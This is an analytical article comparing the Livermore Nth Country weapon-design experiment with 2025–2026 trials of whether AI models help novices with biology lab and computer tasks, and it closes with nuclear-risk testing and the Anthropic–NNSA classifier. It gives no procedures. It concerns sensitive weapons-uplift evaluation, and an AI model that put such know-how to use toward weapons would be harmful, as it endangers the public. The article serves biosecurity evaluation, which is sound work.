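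Experts disagree about whether a non-state group could build a bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos weapon designer, argued in the 1970s that a group with stolen fissile material could make a crude bomb from readily available items. Edward Teller, one of Livermore's founders, called the idea of a secret garage bomb a myth. Taylor and his co-authors were more cautious in a later analysis. They concluded that terrorists could still succeed but would need specialists in several fields, and that inexperienced people would probably make mistakes even when following published procedures. Lewis and colleagues go further than Selden or Taylor, writing that nuclear weapons are feasible only for "large state-like actors" even with perfect knowledge.

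In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a term paper on the design of a crude atomic bomb. He wanted to show that if a student could design one from public documents, terrorists could too. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, held a security clearance and told Phillips that he could not give him any information beyond what was in the library. Dyson gave the paper an A. He later wrote that he was frightened by how quickly and easily a 20-year-old had collected the information.

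Phillips's success is even less certain than Livermore's, though newspapers called him the "A-Bomb Kid". Nobody built the bomb, and no weapons laboratory has published an evaluation of the design. Dyson graded it as a student's work, and his alarm was about the research behind it. Phillips also had no fissile material, and his paper didn't solve the problem of getting it, which would be a terrorist's main obstacle.

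## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

The Livermore designers spent much of their time finding publications and deciding which ones to trust. Someone with an AI model can ask it to do part of that work. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on questions about nuclear, biological and other weapons, and *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said a key risk was that the model could quickly gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert. The chemist and writer Ashutosh Jogalekar has made a similar argument from John Aristotle Phillips's term paper, pointing out that AI models are good at assembling scattered public facts.

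Researchers measure this kind of help as uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing models, counts only what a model adds to internet searches, open literature and other public tools. A novice's success with AI is therefore weak evidence of uplift, because the same novice might have succeeded with a library. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Livermore didn't have one, but a single team was enough to test whether three physicists could design a weapon at all.

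The best evidence on uplift comes from biology, where many researchers worry that AI could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The biology trials resemble the Nth Country Experiment closely enough to make a comparison useful, although the researchers who ran them do not present them as its successors and writers on AI seldom mention the experiment.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest hands-on trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet,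 and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content.

Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a relatively safe virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

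Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show an effect, but nine successes are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

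The results for single tasks are more informative because more people succeeded. Active Site published the rates in its own summary of the trial:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

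The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how low the success rates were, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The results are good evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models and weak evidence for a modest one.

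Even this result was lower than most specialists had expected. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher on the trial, reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the result.

The Los Alamos laboratory has run a much smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a job of about three days. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in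 its favour about one time in four.

A second attempt narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues report totals of four successes with AI and three without, but they describe only one further success in the internet group, which would make two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the totals do not measure what novices could do alone. The team called the study a pilot and drew mostly practical lessons from it. For example, an earlier version of the set-up used a model that accepted speech and video, and the model repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

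### Novices at a computer

AI made a much bigger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology tests. The novices had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They also beat human experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

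Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This seems to be a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), because they give an odds-ratio interval for it, from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so it was about 3.5 times as high. The improvement is large by either measure, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

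The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the 47 participants with a background in science or engineering, most of whom did a single programming task. The other ten answered the written questions over two months, switching between AI and the internet from one task to the next.

AI did not help in one exercise, in which both groups received the published paper containing the key method. Participants without AI scored slightly higher, at 58% against 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of AI's benefit in the other exercises came from finding the right information, and a bibliography like the Livermore designers' could be valuable for the same reason. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise and the models refused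 some requests, which may also have affected the scores.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that AI helped non-experts. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with those using only the internet.

### Why the results differ

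One explanation is that on-screen tests don't measure the skills a novice needs in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants often did not know what to ask next or how to recognise a bad answer. The Livermore designers, who were far better prepared, also found that framing the right questions was a major part of their problem.

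Text may also be a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

But the models' bad advice was also to blame. On the DNA task, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, so although the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to request the right ones. Of the core tasks, this one depended most on information and least on manual skill, and it was the only one of the five in which the AI group did worse. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants'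 conversations with the models and found frequent bad advice. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the novices back.

This matters for anyone relying on the 2025 result today, because a model's mistakes are much easier to fix than a novice's lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, but they did not test whether new novices did better with it in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, along with remaining weaknesses, but the test involves no human users and so cannot measure uplift either. Trials also struggle to keep up with new models. METR counted four new leading models released during the Active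 Site trial, and put the trial's cost at $1.9 million.

### The dispute over laboratory skill

Brent and McKelvey (2025), two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They begin with a Norwegian extremist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a large bomb. From his case and earlier attempts to document work with viruses, they derive a list of what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that AI models can put all of it into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

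The argument has two gaps. The Norwegian's success is weak evidence about how many others would fail, and his work was in chemistry. Also, no novice tried to follow the models' guidance in a laboratory, where the Active Site participants had so much trouble.

Olvera argues the opposite in *Tacit Knowledge*. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. Written instructions can tell a novice to handle a sample gently, but what counts as gentle depends on the sample, and a novice may ruin it without knowing why. She cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained specialists and about $1 billion but harmed nobody when it tried to spread anthrax from a rooftop. Olvera expects automated laboratories to take over some of these hands-on skills eventually.

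The Active Site results do not fully support either side. Olvera's first example of a deceptively hard skill is measuring out small amounts of liquid, yet about four in five novices in both groups met a strict standard for it without a teacher. More than half of the internet group also learned to keep human cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult for the reasons Olvera gives. So people can pick up some tacit skills faster than biologists tend to assume. But very few participants could do everything the core sequence required, and people attempting a real project would face more steps and have to supply their own laboratory.

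Other recent evidence suggests that practical work remains a bottleneck. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still lists limited experimental skill as a significant barrier for non-experts. Professional scientists have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

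The UK AI Security Institute gives a more favorable account of the models. It says novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in the cell-growing task and did not find it. The institute's report doesn't give the number of participants or the results of a comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed.

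### How close the trials come to Livermore

| | Livermore | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three physicists with new doctorates | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Time | About three man-years | Up to 156 hours each | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Help allowed | Published literature; written answers from the committee | Internet, plus AI models for one group | Internet, plus AI models in one condition |
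| Comparison group | None | 76 people with the internet only | Participants with the internet only |
| Physical work | Some experiments by laboratory staff; no weapon | Yes, by the participants | None |
| How success was judged | By the laboratory, on paper and by computer, with no minimum yield | By measuring samples without knowing who had AI | By scoring answers and programs |

The Livermore experiment's task was closer to that of the computer study, since both ended with something on paper or a screen. The gap between the computer study's result and the Active Site result is a good reason not to treat a finished design as a finished weapon.

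Like the Livermore committee, the AI models answered questions for people working from public information. The committee gave sound answers and volunteered nothing, whereas the mid-2025 models gave a great deal of unrequested information, some of it wrong, to people who often could not recognize the errors. The designers would probably have been much better at catching them.

The comparison is weakest on materials. Livermore and Active Site both left out the problem of obtaining them, but this omission matters far more for a nuclear weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, while biological threats start from substances that are abundant in nature and need only common equipment. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers in biology. If a future trial found that AI let novices complete this kind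 of work reliably, that would be more worrying than three physicists designing a bomb when they had no plutonium to build it.

The other big difference is the participants. Livermore chose its designers for their ability to do independent research, so a closer modern equivalent would be a trial with trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even basic university training in biology may help people get more out of AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that earlier experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all their participants had very little experience.

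Developers have begun to test experts, so far mostly on written work. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for hypothetical biological threats with its models than with the internet alone. The plans scored 0.64 with the models and 0.37 without them, on a scale from zero to one, though even the best plans were not fully workable. METR wants trials with expert teams to start soon and warns that they will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

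### Nuclear questions put to AI models

Developers have given nuclear weapons less public attention than biology, largely because of the material barrier. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of models that anyone can download, leaves nuclear weapons out of its safety tests on the grounds that the components are hard to obtain and assemble, but adds that such tests matter for the most capable models. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons experts for *Revolution or Evolution* (2025), a study funded by the US Defense Department. They concluded that AI "does not yet constitute a revolution" in the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and expected it to make nuclear programmes more efficient rather than open them to new groups. This is expert opinion, not a measurement of uplift, but it fits the Livermore result, since design was already the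 easy part of a weapons programme in the 1960s.

A company that wants to test whether its models give dangerous answers about nuclear weapons needs people who can tell whether those answers are correct, and they are mostly government staff with security clearances. A correct answer might also count as Restricted Data, as the designers' own notes did.

Anthropic has therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which still has to review the full Livermore design report for release. The agency began assessing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 they announced that they had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones about, for example, power stations or medicine. It sorted 96% of conversations correctly in preliminary tests, and Anthropic began using it to monitor conversations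 with Claude. The classifier does not cover models that people download and run on their own computers.
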